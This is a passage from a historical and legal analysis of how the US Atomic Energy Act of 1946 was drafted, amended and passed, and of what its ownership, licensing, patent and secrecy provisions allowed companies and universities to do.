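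He also wanted the armed forces to hold the weapons. The dispute was practical as well as symbolic. If war began with a surprise attack, bomber crews might first have to get the bombs from a civilian agency, and they would have had little chance to train with them. But under military custody, an officer could hold a usable atomic weapon before any civilian had decided to release it. In early 1946 there were very few bombs, and they took time to assemble, which weakened the case for keeping them close to the aircraft.

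Robert Patterson and James Forrestal, the Secretaries of War and the Navy, also thought the bill excluded the services too completely. Both wanted the armed forces to have a say in the commission's decisions on military uses. Neither disputed that the government should own the material, so the dispute was narrower than the slogans about civilian and military control suggested. It was still awkward for the White House, because two cabinet members were resisting a bill that the president was about to support.

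### Truman's letter

McMahon had asked Truman for his views on S. 1717. The president replied on 1 February 1946 and released the letter the next day. The letter (reprinted in Truman Library 1946) makes five numbered recommendations and is much more specific than his October message.

Truman disagreed with the service secretaries and wanted a commission "composed exclusively of civilians", all of them full-time, though former soldiers could serve. He presented the civilian requirement as an old American principle, embodied in statutes since 1870, when Congress barred Army officers on active duty from civil office. He preferred three commissioners to McMahon's five because larger boards had proved unwieldy.

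Second, Truman wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material. He distinguished this from source material, for which he did not request a monopoly. He also wanted no private patents in the field reserved to the government. He judged the disadvantages of a monopoly small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own substances that affected national safety.

His third recommendation was to keep allowing private patents on machines that used atomic energy, such as a future power plant. The owners would have to license these patents to anyone who applied, at a royalty the government kept reasonable. Inventors would still earn money from their devices but could not use patents to keep competitors out, and a company could build a business on atomic energy without owning the fuel.

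Truman quoted his October message in praise of free inquiry. He asked for "genuine freedom to conduct independent research" and for assurance that controls on information would not "stifle scientific progress". He assumed that there would be controls and left their extent to Congress. He also wanted the commission to coordinate its research with the proposed National Science Foundation.

The last recommendation was that the commission should be able to carry out immediately any international agreement on inspection, the production of fissionable material or the exchange of information. In November Groves had argued that domestic and international control "can and should logically be separated". Truman agreed that the domestic law could come first, but he wanted a law that would not have to be rewritten if international talks succeeded.

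In the letter, Truman supported the main structure of McMahon's bill, including civilian membership, full-time service and government ownership. He did not mention who should hold the weapons, which left Groves's most concrete objection unanswered. Truman had first asked Congress to hurry four months earlier, and he still wanted it to act "with utmost speed".

### The campaign outside Congress

Truman wrote that he had drawn on "expressions of public opinion developed at the hearings". Much of that opinion came from a scientists' movement that had hardly existed in September. Associations had formed at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, but the War Department asked them to keep quiet in public, and they did so for two months after Hiroshima. According to Drueding, the May–Johnson bill gave them a cause. By 31 October, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington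 to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which renamed itself the Federation of American Scientists in January.

The scientists' Washington office was modest and had one secretary. Of the 23 delegates there in November, Drueding counts only six who were 35 or older. One petition from the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge reportedly carried more than a hundred signatures. Urey and Condon lent their names and experience to the effort, but Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Fermi, Conant and Arthur Compton, who already had access to government officials, stayed out of it. The younger scientists had no such access, which helps explain why they turned to newspapers, radio and lecture halls.

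The scientists had an unusual advantage because people wanted to hear about the bomb from those who had built it, and few voters had met a physicist before. The federation lobbied for particular legislation, while a related body, the National Committee for Atomic Information, gave church, labour and education groups material to pass on to their members. Supporters of civilian control included the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation, according to the National WWII Museum. Because the campaign reached farmers and trade unionists, it was harder for senators to dismiss it as a complaint from scientists.

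The scientists also had supporters in Congress. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a California Democrat in the House, had argued against haste during the October fight, saying that "the American people must know more before their representatives act." McMahon appeared publicly with the movement on 28 November, the day Groves testified, when he spoke at an "Atomic Age Dinner" at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York. The programme, listed in a catalogue at Oregon State University, names Condon, Oppenheimer, Szilard and Urey among the guests of honour and includes a statement by Einstein. The other speaker it names is Colonel Paul Tibbets, who had flown the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. McMahon had plainly allied himself with the scientists, although Truman called the committee's hearings impartial and the witness list supports that description.

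Ordinary citizens also wrote to the committee. According to AIP, the committee's correspondence consists mainly of unsolicited letters giving the views of people and organisations, with copies of the replies, and the files also contain petitions. The letters are weak evidence of national opinion because people who write to a Senate committee are those who care most or whose organisation has asked them to write. Any letters that arrived after 20 December came too late to shape the first text of S. 1717, though they could help to defend it.

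The scientists' campaign most clearly affected the timetable, because the October protests slowed the House bill while the Senate was setting up its own inquiry. Its effect on the bill's contents is harder to establish, because lawyers inside the administration wanted several of the same changes for their own reasons. The scientists probably had most influence through Condon, who explained the physics to the senators week after week. The committee later printed an article by him in the appendix to its report on the bill (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946).

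Even so, the lessons had not persuaded the senators of the point the scientists considered most basic. Time's *The Congress*, looking back on five months of argument, reported that the senators agreed the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, "even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard". They disagreed about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

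## The spy case, the amendments and the final votes, February to August 1946

Two weeks after Truman endorsed the main structure of McMahon's bill, American newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had been running a spy ring in Canada. The Special Committee was about to review S. 1717 line by line, and it did most of that work in closed session.

### The news from Ottawa

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet Embassy in Ottawa, had walked out on 5 September 1945 with more than a hundred documents. *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help* (Molinaro, 2017) describes the five months of argument that followed. Canada's prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, wanted to handle the affair quietly because talks with the Soviet Union on controlling atomic weapons were coming. British intelligence officers wanted arrests and interrogations, mainly to get evidence against one British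 physicist. On 3 February 1946 the columnist Drew Pearson told American radio listeners about the case, and the next day King agreed to set up a royal commission. The police then detained the first suspects, and the news was in American papers by 16 February. There were eventually 22 arrests.

The Army quickly treated the spy case as a reason for Congress to strengthen the secrecy laws. A United Press story of 18 February, reprinted in *Canada espionage case (2-15-46)*, quoted Groves and reported that Army experts were gravely concerned about "multiple leaks" of bomb secrets. The experts cited a lack of legal guards for confidential information. The complaint had some merit, because the Espionage Act was hard to use against anyone but a deliberate spy. But a tougher American law on publishing would have done little to stop a British physicist in Montreal whom the Army had let into its Chicago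 laboratory.

McMahon called Groves, Secretary of State James Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), to a closed session. Groves told the senators that the physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. The British police did not arrest May until 4 March, so the senators probably heard his name before the public did. Much less is known about what Hoover and Byrnes said. Hoover's agents had spent the autumn following other leads on Soviet spying in the United States, and Byrnes handled diplomacy with Moscow.

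The committee could not check Groves's statements about espionage against other witnesses' testimony, as it had been able to do in November with his testimony on radiation. Everyone else who knew the details of the espionage also worked for a government that was keeping them secret.

### What the spies had obtained

According to Molinaro, officials agreed that the leaks posed little threat and worried more about how far Soviet agents had penetrated government offices. The exception was May, who worked at the British and Canadian atomic laboratory in Montreal. He later admitted giving a Soviet contact a written report on atomic research and tiny samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233. Guy Liddell of MI5, the British security service, thought May would be most valuable to the Soviet Union as a general adviser if he went there. May had never worked at Los Alamos, and what he handed over did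 not amount to a bomb design.

After the royal commission's first interim report, the *New York Times* pointed out that a Soviet military attaché could have got much of the other material by asking for it. The commission's final report, by Taschereau and Kellock (1946), is dated 27 June, nearly four weeks after the Senate passed the bill. Even the American government was short of facts, and on 14 June its military attaché in Ottawa was still asking Canadian intelligence whether Soviet agents had obtained samples of uranium-235 or plutonium, or any drawings of the bomb.

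A far more damaging leak had come from Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, described the plutonium bomb in detail to a Soviet courier in 1945. He did not confess until 1950. The senators who feared that spies had stolen atomic secrets were right, although the Canadian case was weak evidence of such theft.

### Whether someone leaked the story to hurt the bill

Pearson's broadcast came the day after the White House released Truman's letter supporting S. 1717, and the timing has raised suspicion that someone leaked the case to damage the bill. Groves is the obvious suspect, since he opposed the bill and knew about the case.

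The surviving documents suggest a different explanation. Molinaro quotes an October 1945 MI5 memorandum that discussed using "an inspired but unofficial leakage to the press" to bring about an inquiry and prosecutions. On 7 December Malcolm MacDonald, the British High Commissioner in Ottawa, wrote that perhaps only a press leak or further alarming revelations would get King to act. Both documents were written before McMahon introduced S. 1717. By 10 January, more than three weeks before Truman's letter, a British intelligence representative had met Pearson and believed that Pearson already knew about Gouzenko.

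Historians have generally blamed the leak on Hoover, who wanted to stop the creation of a central intelligence agency and could use a spy scandal to show the FBI's worth. Molinaro thinks British officials were probably behind it, though he concedes that no one knows who talked to Pearson. None of the motives he discusses concerns S. 1717. The FBI gained from the final Act, which made it responsible for investigating every violation, but that is poor evidence of what Hoover wanted in January.

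British officials influenced how Americans understood the case. They feared that the American press would blame Britain for employing May, so William Stephenson, who ran British intelligence in New York, advised the Canadians to "play up" the American side of the story if it came out. Readers in Washington would then think first of Soviet interest in American military secrets, the version most likely to alarm a senator working on an atomic energy bill. The opponents of S. 1717 probably did not cause the leak, but they could use the news as soon as it appeared.

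### Vandenberg's military committee

S. 1717 as introduced gave the armed forces no formal part in the commission's work. Patterson and Forrestal had asked for one, and in the weeks after the spy story Vandenberg wrote an amendment to provide it. He proposed a military board that the commission would have to consult on anything the board thought related to "the common defense and security". The board could appeal to the president if it believed the commission was endangering security. The Special Committee adopted the amendment on 12 March, and only McMahon voted against it.

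Critics objected mainly to the amendment's breadth. Almost anything in the field could affect security, including ore contracts, university research and the supply of isotopes to hospitals, and the board would decide for itself which subjects qualified. If a civilian commission had to explain each decision to officers who could then take it to the president, it might soon start clearing decisions with them in advance. Vandenberg's supporters could reply that the board would have no vote and no power to give orders. The services would have to defend the country with weapons that a civilian agency designed and stored, so they had a fair claim to know what it was doing.

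The scientists' federation and the groups that had joined it in the winter could now campaign against one short amendment that was easy to explain. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, warned that it could lead to military fascism, and the committee received protests from around the country. The phrase "civilian control" had described the issue only loosely in October, when the War Department was offering to give up its plants. It fitted this dispute better, because the committee was deciding how far officers could intervene in a civilian agency.

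Vandenberg was an unlikely supporter of a military role. He had delayed the War Department's bill in October 1945, and in July 1946 he would lead the opposition to putting an officer on the commission. On 2 April the committee accepted a narrower version of his amendment that he could also support.

The U.S. Congress's *An Act for the development and control of atomic energy*, the text that Truman signed, contains the final compromise. It lets the Secretaries of War and the Navy decide how many members the Military Liaison Committee has and who they are. The Commission must consult the committee on any atomic subject that the committee itself considers military. The Act's examples are designing, making, storing and using bombs, setting aside material for military research, and controlling what people may learn about weapons. The Commission must keep the committee fully informed of such matters,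 and the committee must tell the Commission about all the atomic work of the two departments.

The committee can make written recommendations. If it thinks the Commission has harmed either department's responsibilities by acting or failing to act, it can complain to the two secretaries. Either secretary can then refer the matter to the president, whose decision is final. The officers therefore need a civilian secretary's support to appeal to the president. *Atomic Power*, the N.Z. Press Association's report on the Senate's vote, left out that step and said the committee could protest to the president.

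The compromise replaced "security" with "military applications", which removed most civilian research from the reach of the services' committee. But the committee still decided which subjects were military, and the Commission could not refuse to discuss them. The original S. 1717 gave the services no such right.

### From "Dissemination" to "Control"

The committee also rewrote the section on information that spring, with much less public notice. Section 9 of S. 1717, "Dissemination of Information", had opened with a permission. In the final text it became section 10, "Control of Information", which opens by making it the Commission's policy to control the spread of restricted data so as to "assure the common defense and security".

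The definitions changed along with the policy. S. 1717 had separated basic from technical information, but section 10 defines restricted data by subject, as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. A physicist could no longer justify publishing a figure on any of these subjects by arguing that it was basic science.

The amendments also made restriction the default. Data in the three subjects stays restricted unless the Commission releases it, which it can do if it thinks publication would not harm security. A scientist who wants to publish has to wait for the Commission to act.

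S. 1717 had relied mainly on existing espionage law to punish the disclosure of secrets, and section 10 added new offences. Anyone who passed on restricted data with reason to believe that it would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Intent to do either raised the maximum to twenty years and $20,000. A person who intended to injure the United States could receive life imprisonment or death, but only if the jury recommended it. The higher penalties also applied to acquiring the data with such intent, and to removing or tampering with documents that contained it.

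Some of the scientists' language survived. The Commission still had to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, to allow the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs. Its research contracts could not forbid publication unless the law already did. That clause would have pleased critics of the Manhattan Project, which had kept its secrets largely through contracts. The Attorney General also had to advise the Commission about each prosecution under the section before personally directing it.

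Other clauses barred the Commission from employing anyone, except in an emergency, until the FBI had reported on that person's character, associations and loyalty. Contractors and licensees had to agree that only people whom the FBI had investigated and the Commission had approved would see restricted data. People the Manhattan Project had already cleared could continue while the FBI investigated them.

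The spy case only partly explains the new section. Groves had objected to the security provisions of S. 1717 before the story broke, and most of the senators already thought the United States had a secret to keep. In his letter, Truman had assumed some control over information. A stricter text would very likely have emerged without Gouzenko, but the committee might have kept the distinction between basic and technical information and tightened only the rules on technical information. After February, a senator who defended free dissemination would have had to explain why he was relaxing the rules just after Soviet agents had been caught. The scientists were also busy with Vandenberg's amendment, which was much easier to explain at a public meeting than a definition in section 10.

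### The Senate vote

The Special Committee held further hearings on the bill on 4 and 8 April, according to the catalogue entry for the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy's *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946, hearings* (1946). It reported the amended text on 19 April. The report, McMahon's *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946), had 125 pages. Its appendix reprinted Condon's article, the joint statement on atomic energy by the American, British and Canadian leaders, and a reading list, so a senator who had missed the hearings could learn the outlines of the subject from the report.

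The bill now also created the Joint Committee, with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from one party. The Commission would have to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill mainly about atomic energy would go to it. In 1944 only eight members of Congress had known what they were paying for. The Joint Committee would extend that knowledge to a somewhat larger group, although its members would often have to keep information secret from their colleagues.

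The Senate passed the bill on 1 June by voice vote, so there is no record of how individual senators voted. The N.Z. Press Association called it an agreed bill, with sponsors from both parties. Most of the likely opponents, including Johnson, the Senate sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, sat on the Special Committee and had already settled their differences there.

### The bill in the House

The House had never created a special committee on atomic energy, so the bill went to May's Military Affairs Committee, which already dominated the subject in the House. On 20 December 1945, the day McMahon introduced S. 1717, Representative Adolph Sabath introduced a resolution on developing atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and that resolution also went to Military Affairs (Congressional Record, 1945).

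May's committee held hearings from 11 to 26 June, according to the catalogue entry for the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy, hearings* (1946). The previous October, May had tried to finish hearings in a day. Delay now suited the bill's opponents, because Congress would soon adjourn for the autumn elections and the bill would lapse if it had not passed by January. The committee's report, May's *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946), is dated 10 July. May's influence was falling that month because a Senate committee was investigating his dealings with wartime munitions makers. A jury convicted him of bribery the following year.

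The Senate had left the commission to civilians and given the armed services a liaison committee. On the floor, the House voted to put one military representative on the commission itself, Time reported. An officer with one vote out of five could not have controlled the commission, but he would have taken part in every decision, including civilian ones, whereas Vandenberg's compromise had confined the services to military subjects.

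The Senate bill provided for sharing knowledge about the industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations once there were safeguards against military use. On 19 July the House struck out that provision by 99 votes to 94, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946), a New Zealand newspaper report. Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, argued that the provision amounted to a promise in advance to share industrial secrets. Fewer than half of the members voted, and three switched votes would have reversed the result.

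Helen Gahagan Douglas, who had sponsored McMahon's bill in the House, defended the information section against the charge that it would give away the secret of the bomb. She argued that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that freer research might keep the country ahead in science. By then the section was far stricter than the one McMahon had introduced, but many House members still thought it lenient.

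Congress also disagreed over patents. The Senate text, which largely followed Truman's February scheme, barred private patents on producing fissionable material or using it in weapons, and made licensing compulsory for other important inventions. Members who cared about private enterprise saw this as confiscation. The House replaced the section with one more favourable to patent owners and added harsher penalties for giving away secrets.

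The House passed its version of the McMahon bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. Many of the 265 had voted for changes that the Senate was unlikely to accept, so the vote is a poor measure of support for the Senate's version. It does show that few members wanted to pass no law and leave atomic energy with the Army.

### What survived the conference

The conference committee had only a few days. Its 13-page report, May's *Atomic energy act of 1946, conference report to accompany S. 1717* (1946), is dated 25 July, and both chambers accepted it the next day, according to AIP. Truman signed the bill on 1 August, one day before Congress adjourned.

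According to Time, the senators, led by Vandenberg, insisted on a civilian commission until the House gave way. Vandenberg's role helps explain the result, because House members could hardly accuse him of indifference to defence. He was a senior Republican who had already won the armed services a voice, whereas McMahon was a first-term Democrat identified with the scientists.

The House did get an officer into the agency at a lower level. Under the Act, the director of the Commission's Division of Military Application "shall be a member of the armed forces". A separate clause says that an officer "may" hold the job without losing his commission. The clauses fit together awkwardly, which suggests that the conferees added the requirement to a text that had only allowed an officer to serve as director.

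The Senate won almost completely on patents. Atomic Insights, a blog that draws on Miller's 1948 history, describes a 90-minute speech in which Senator Eugene Millikin argued to the conferees that only the Senate section would protect secrecy and serve the public in a field that taxpayers had paid to develop. The blog presents his motives as suspect because he had invested in oil shale, a possible competitor of atomic power. The investment may have mattered to him, but he was defending much the same scheme as Truman's, and Miller praised the speech.

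The Senate's supporters kept the exchange of industrial information with other countries, once safeguards exist, as one of the purposes set out at the beginning of the Act. But Elston's side won a prohibition in Section 10, which forbids any such exchange until Congress declares by joint resolution that the safeguards are effective and enforceable. Britain and Canada had the most to lose, because they had helped to build the bomb and expected cooperation to continue.

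The harsher penalties, including the death penalty, also survived. *The President and the Bomb* counts the heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy among the late changes that thwarted some of the scientists' aims. As Atomic Archive says, the conference removed most of the substantive House amendments, but nearly all the ones it kept made the law stricter about secrecy.

### What changed between October and August

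The main structure of the 1946 Act came from the public part of the debate. When McMahon introduced S. 1717, after weeks of open hearings, it already provided for full-time commissioners and government ownership, and both provisions survived every later stage. The exclusion of military officers from the commission also survived, although in the final text it depends on older law. The Act requires members of the scientific advisory committee to come "from civilian life" but has no such requirement for the commissioners. Existing statutes already barred serving officers from civil posts, and the Act makes an exception only for the director of military application.

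The president gained some power over the commission and lost some. The May–Johnson bill would have let the commission choose its own administrator, whereas the Act had the president appoint the general manager with the Senate's consent. But the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Smith and his colleagues had objected to such limits in October, but the limits returned without a public fight. The first commissioners' terms would all end after two years, giving the president an early chance to replace them.

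Groves had asked who would hold the weapons. Under the act, the civilian Commission would hold them at first, but the president could order it to deliver them to the armed forces without a new law. He could also let the services make their own. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year.

The military liaison committee is the clearest case of public pressure changing the text. The Special Committee gave it a broad remit in a closed session, then narrowed that remit within three weeks after protests. The Special Committee also rewrote Section 10 in those weeks, after secret testimony about spies and before anyone had published a full account of what the spies had taken. No comparable campaign made the senators reconsider. The ban on industrial exchange passed its main test in open debate, by five votes, and the conferees then settled its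 wording in private.

The table compares the three texts. Some of its details on the May–Johnson bill come from the War Department's July draft. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* gives the bill's maximum fine as $100,000, while other accounts give $10,000.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | S. 1717 as introduced, December 1945 | 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time; hard for the president to remove; they choose the administrator | Five, full-time | Five, full-time; removable only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance; the president appoints the general manager |
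| Military role | Officers can be commissioners and, in some circumstances, administrator or deputy | No formal role; civilians hold the weapons | Military Liaison Committee; an officer directs military application; the president can transfer weapons to the services |
| Ownership | The commission takes over the Army's plants and stocks and can buy or condemn ore and land | The government owns all fissionable material and is its only producer | Government ownership of all fissionable material, with limited exceptions for producing it in research; licences for source material |
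| Research | Under the commission's control, with a promise of restraint | Presumed free | The Commission must support private research; its contracts cannot add limits on publication |
| Information | Security rules written by the commission | Basic science free; "maximum liberality" for technical information | Restricted data stays secret until the Commission releases it; no industrial exchange with other nations until Congress finds the safeguards effective |
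| Patents | The commission can impose secrecy orders (July draft) | Still in dispute: in February Truman asked for a ban in the government's field and compulsory licences elsewhere | None for producing fissionable material or for weapons; compulsory licences for other important inventions |
| Penalties | Up to ten years in prison, and a fine of $10,000 or $100,000 | Mainly existing espionage law for secrets | For secrets, up to ten or twenty years depending on intent; life or death if the person meant to injure the United States and the jury recommends it |
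| Oversight by Congress | Audit of spending, with exemptions (July draft); no special committee | No joint committee | Joint Committee of eighteen members; reports to Congress twice a year |

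## Government ownership and licensing, and whether a president could have ordered them

After Truman signed U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), an American company could still mine uranium, but it needed a licence to sell the ore and could not own plutonium. The Act has 21 sections, and sections 4 to 7 contain most of its limits on what private people could make, hold and use. A president could have imposed few of those limits alone in peacetime.

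### Plants, materials and weapons

Section 4 makes it unlawful for anyone except the Commission to produce fissionable material or to own a facility for producing it. "Producing" includes both separating uranium-235 from natural uranium and making plutonium, so the ban covers enrichment plants and reactors. The government has to own the plants, but the Commission may hire companies to run them, as the Army had done. Contractors need approval to subcontract any of the work and must accept frequent inspections.

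The Act exempts a facility from government ownership if it is useful for research and, in the Commission's opinion, could not produce enough material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time". The Act does not define a reasonable period or give the amount of material in a bomb, which was secret. The exemption resembles Karl Compton's suggestion to the Interim Committee in July 1945 that small experiments should stay free of control. Under either rule, scientists working on a small enough scale would not have to prove their intentions were good.

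Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material in the United States, including any made later. The Commission could bring new materials under these rules by adding them to the definition, without going back to Congress. Former owners received compensation and could keep the material on their premises with permission. From sixty days after the Act took effect, it was a crime to possess or transfer fissionable material without authorisation, and private import and export were illegal altogether. The same clause forbade anyone to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing the material abroad, so an American company could not avoid the law by building its plant in Canada.

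The rules on source material were lighter. Private owners could keep their uranium and thorium mines. People needed a licence only to sell, deliver, receive or export the material after it had been mined, and the Commission could exempt quantities it thought unimportant. It could refuse a licence to protect its own supplies or national security, and it could buy or condemn any ore it needed. Congress also wanted people to look for more uranium, so the Commission could guarantee prices in advance and could not demand reports that it thought would discourage independent prospectors.

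Section 6 let the Commission make bombs only with the president's yearly consent, so the authority to make more would lapse if a president did nothing. Under section 4, the president also decided each year how much fissionable material the Commission's plants would produce. Anyone else needed the Commission's authorisation to make or acquire an atomic weapon, although section 6 did not restrict weapons research. Section 6 covered only who made and kept the weapons, and no other section mentioned their use in war, though *The President and the Bomb* notes that people often cite the Act as the legal basis for a president's power to order a nuclear attack.

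### Reporting to Congress before licensing a new use

Congress wrote section 7 for industries that did not yet exist. In 1946 nobody had generated useful electricity from a reactor, and Congress acknowledged in section 1 that it could not yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society. Section 7 therefore required the Commission to estimate those effects before licensing anything.

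Anyone making or exporting equipment that used atomic energy, or using atomic energy themselves, needed a licence. Before issuing one, the Commission had to conclude that the use had become "of practical value". It then had to send the president a report with all the facts about the use, an estimate of its "social, political, economic, and international effects", and any recommendations for new laws. The president would pass the report to Congress with his own recommendations.

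The Commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. Days when either chamber was adjourned for more than three days did not count. If a report arrived two months before a long summer adjournment, about thirty days of the wait would remain when members came back.

After that the Commission could issue licences "unless hereafter prohibited by law". To stop a new use, Congress would have to pass a bill through both chambers and either get the president's signature or override his veto. The procedure gave Congress time and information but no veto of its own, and a licence did not depend on whether the predicted effects were good. Each report covered a kind of use rather than a single applicant, so one report on power stations could cover many licences.

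The procedure left more room for delay before the report reached Congress. The Commission decided when a use had become practical, and section 7 set no deadline for its report or for the president to send it on. A company with a working design could not easily have forced either to act. The procedure can be defended on the ground that most members of Congress had learned of the bomb only after Hiroshima, and section 7 ensured that they would hear about the next large application in advance. But companies would have had to invest for years without knowing whether Congress would let them use the result.

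After the ninety days, the Commission had to offer non-exclusive licences to applicants who met its conditions, as far as it had material to supply. The applicant's purpose had to be useful enough to justify the material it would consume. The applicant also had to be equipped to observe the Commission's safety standards, which section 12 let the Commission issue as binding regulations, and had to hand over technical data that would help others start similar work. Every licence ran for a fixed period, and the Commission could revoke it at any time under procedures it wrote itself, so a bank would have had reason to hesitate before lending money for a power station.

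The Commission, in consultation with the Attorney General, also had to refuse a licence or attach conditions to it if the licensee's activities "might serve to maintain or to foster the growth of monopoly". Private monopoly was a practical concern because General Electric and the chemical company Monsanto would have entered a civilian market with knowledge that taxpayers had paid for. The Atomic Energy Commission's first report to Congress (1947) listed them as the prime contractors for the atomic power programme the Commission had inherited from the Army. The duty to share technical data would have reduced their advantage.

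### Patents, penalties and the courts

Section 11 barred new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Other patents stayed valid but could not be enforced against anyone who used the invention for those purposes or for atomic research. The inventor of a new pump could therefore charge an oil refinery for using it but not the plutonium works at Hanford. For the use at Hanford, the inventor could only ask the Commission for an award. Inventors had sixty days to report anything useful for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, unless they had already described it in a patent application.

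Inventors could still patent civilian devices, but the Commission had to declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was important enough to the Act's purposes. Anyone with a section 7 licence could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty. The Commission set the royalty if the parties could not agree, and no court could order the user to stop. Newman and Miller, who had both worked on the bill, wrote in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that security and private property "collided head-on" in the patent section. They thought the struggle over patents was the bitterest of the whole debate.

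The Commission had to pay just compensation for property it took under sections 5 and 11, and it made the first valuation. An owner who thought the valuation too low received half of it and could sue for the rest. This was harsher than the wartime practice in Tennessee, where landowners could draw at least 85 per cent while they contested the price.

Section 16 sets penalties according to the danger of the activity. The table gives the maximum for a wilful offence by someone who did not mean to harm the United States or help another country.

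| Activity | Rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Producing fissionable material, or owning a plant that can | Only the Commission, apart from small research facilities | Five years and $10,000 |
| Making or acquiring equipment for such a plant | Licence, except for research | Five years and $10,000 |
| Possessing or transferring fissionable material | Commission's authorisation; no private import or export | Five years and $10,000 |
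| Making or acquiring an atomic weapon | Commission's authorisation | Five years and $10,000 |
| Selling, receiving or exporting source material | Licence, except for unimportant quantities | Two years and $5,000 |
| Using atomic energy in industry | Licence, after the report and the ninety days | Two years and $5,000 |

Intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign country raised the maximum penalty in every case to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine, the same as for offences involving secrets. Only the offences that otherwise carried five years could bring life imprisonment or death, under the same conditions as for secrets. The Commission could also ask a court to stop someone who was about to break the law. That power would often have mattered more than the penalties, because a reactor takes a long time to build and is hard to hide.

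Private parties could also take the Commission to court. Section 14 made the Commission subject from the start to the review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on federal agencies that Truman had signed seven weeks earlier. A company refused a licence could ask a judge to overturn the refusal as arbitrary or unlawful. This would probably have been difficult, because many of the powers in the Atomic Energy Act depend on "the opinion of the Commission", and a judge who could not see the secret figures behind an opinion would have had trouble showing that it was unreasonable.

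### A company that wants a power reactor

If an electricity company had built and run a reactor in 1947 that used natural uranium and produced 100 megawatts of heat, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel would have turned into plutonium, whether or not the company wanted any.

The company can try to buy natural uranium for fuel. Natural uranium is source material, so under section 5 the seller and the company need a licence for the transfer. The Commission might refuse because it needs the uranium itself, but it could legally grant the licence.

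Under the Act, a reactor counted as a facility for producing fissionable material because it could make plutonium. So did any important part specially designed for it. A manufacturer needed a licence under section 4 to build either, and the Commission could grant one, for example to build a reactor for the government.

Section 4 forbids the company to own the reactor unless the research exemption applies, and that exemption covers only reactors that the Commission considers unable to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. A reactor of this type makes very roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At 100 megawatts it would produce six kilograms, about the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, in two months, so the Commission could not honestly find that it qualified.

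A section 7 licence would not help the company. Even if the Commission had reported to Congress on atomic power and the required ninety days had passed, no licence may allow an activity "if fissionable material is produced incident to such activity", except as the sections on research and production permit. The Commission cannot waive this rule, so the company would have to persuade Congress to amend the Act. If it went ahead anyway, its managers would risk five years in prison, although the Commission would probably get a court order to stop them early in construction.

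The company's engineers might suggest changing the fuel. A reactor that runs on nearly pure uranium-235 makes very little plutonium, so the ban on production would be less of an obstacle. But the company would depend on the Commission for enriched uranium, and section 5 forbids the Commission from letting any applicant obtain enough for a bomb. A 100-megawatt reactor would use up about forty kilograms of uranium-235 a year. The company would also have to wait for the report and the ninety days.

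A company could still work for the government under section 4, which allowed it to run a reactor that the Commission owned. General Electric was in roughly this position at Hanford. Under section 7, the Commission could sell surplus energy from its plutonium reactors to utilities at prices that kept the resale price reasonable. *Federal Control of Health and Safety Standards in Peacetime Private Atomic Energy* (Estep 1954) described the field under the 1946 Act as "a virtual government monopoly", which is accurate for power reactors.

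### A university that wants a research quantity

A physics department that wanted a few grams of plutonium to measure how it absorbs neutrons would apply to the Commission under section 5 and describe the experiment. It would not need a licence under section 7, because research is exempt, and it would not have to wait for a report to Congress.

The Act's wording favors a university department that applies for a few grams of plutonium for research. The Commission is "directed" to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", as far as practicable, and may do so without charge. A few grams are also much too little for a bomb. However, the Commission can put its own needs first, and it must refuse an applicant who cannot meet its safety standards or whose use of the material would endanger national security. If it approves the request, the plutonium remains government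 property. The Commission must take it back if the department ignores the safety rules or uses the material for something not described in its application.

The department could go further and build a small experimental reactor. If the Commission accepted that the reactor could not make enough plutonium for a bomb in a reasonable time, the university could own it and would need no licence to build it. Any plutonium it made would belong to the Commission, which would have to pay for it if private money had financed the research. Section 10 requires regular reports and frequent inspections, and its rules on restricted data would still limit what the physicists could publish.

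The university and the electricity company would both have made plutonium in a reactor. The law treated them differently mainly because of how much they would make, but the university still depended on the Commission's judgement about what was practicable. A commission that wanted to keep plutonium for weapons could have been slow to supply it to physicists without clearly breaking the law.

### What a president could have done alone

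A president could not have made it a crime to produce plutonium privately. Only Congress can create federal crimes, and the Supreme Court had held since 1812 that federal courts could not punish conduct that no statute forbade. A presidential order could carry a prison term only if a statute already punished disobeying it. The War Production Board's wartime restriction on uranium sales worked this way. The Atomic Energy Commission reported in January 1947 that a successor office was still applying the restriction, but Congress had extended the power behind it only to the end of March.

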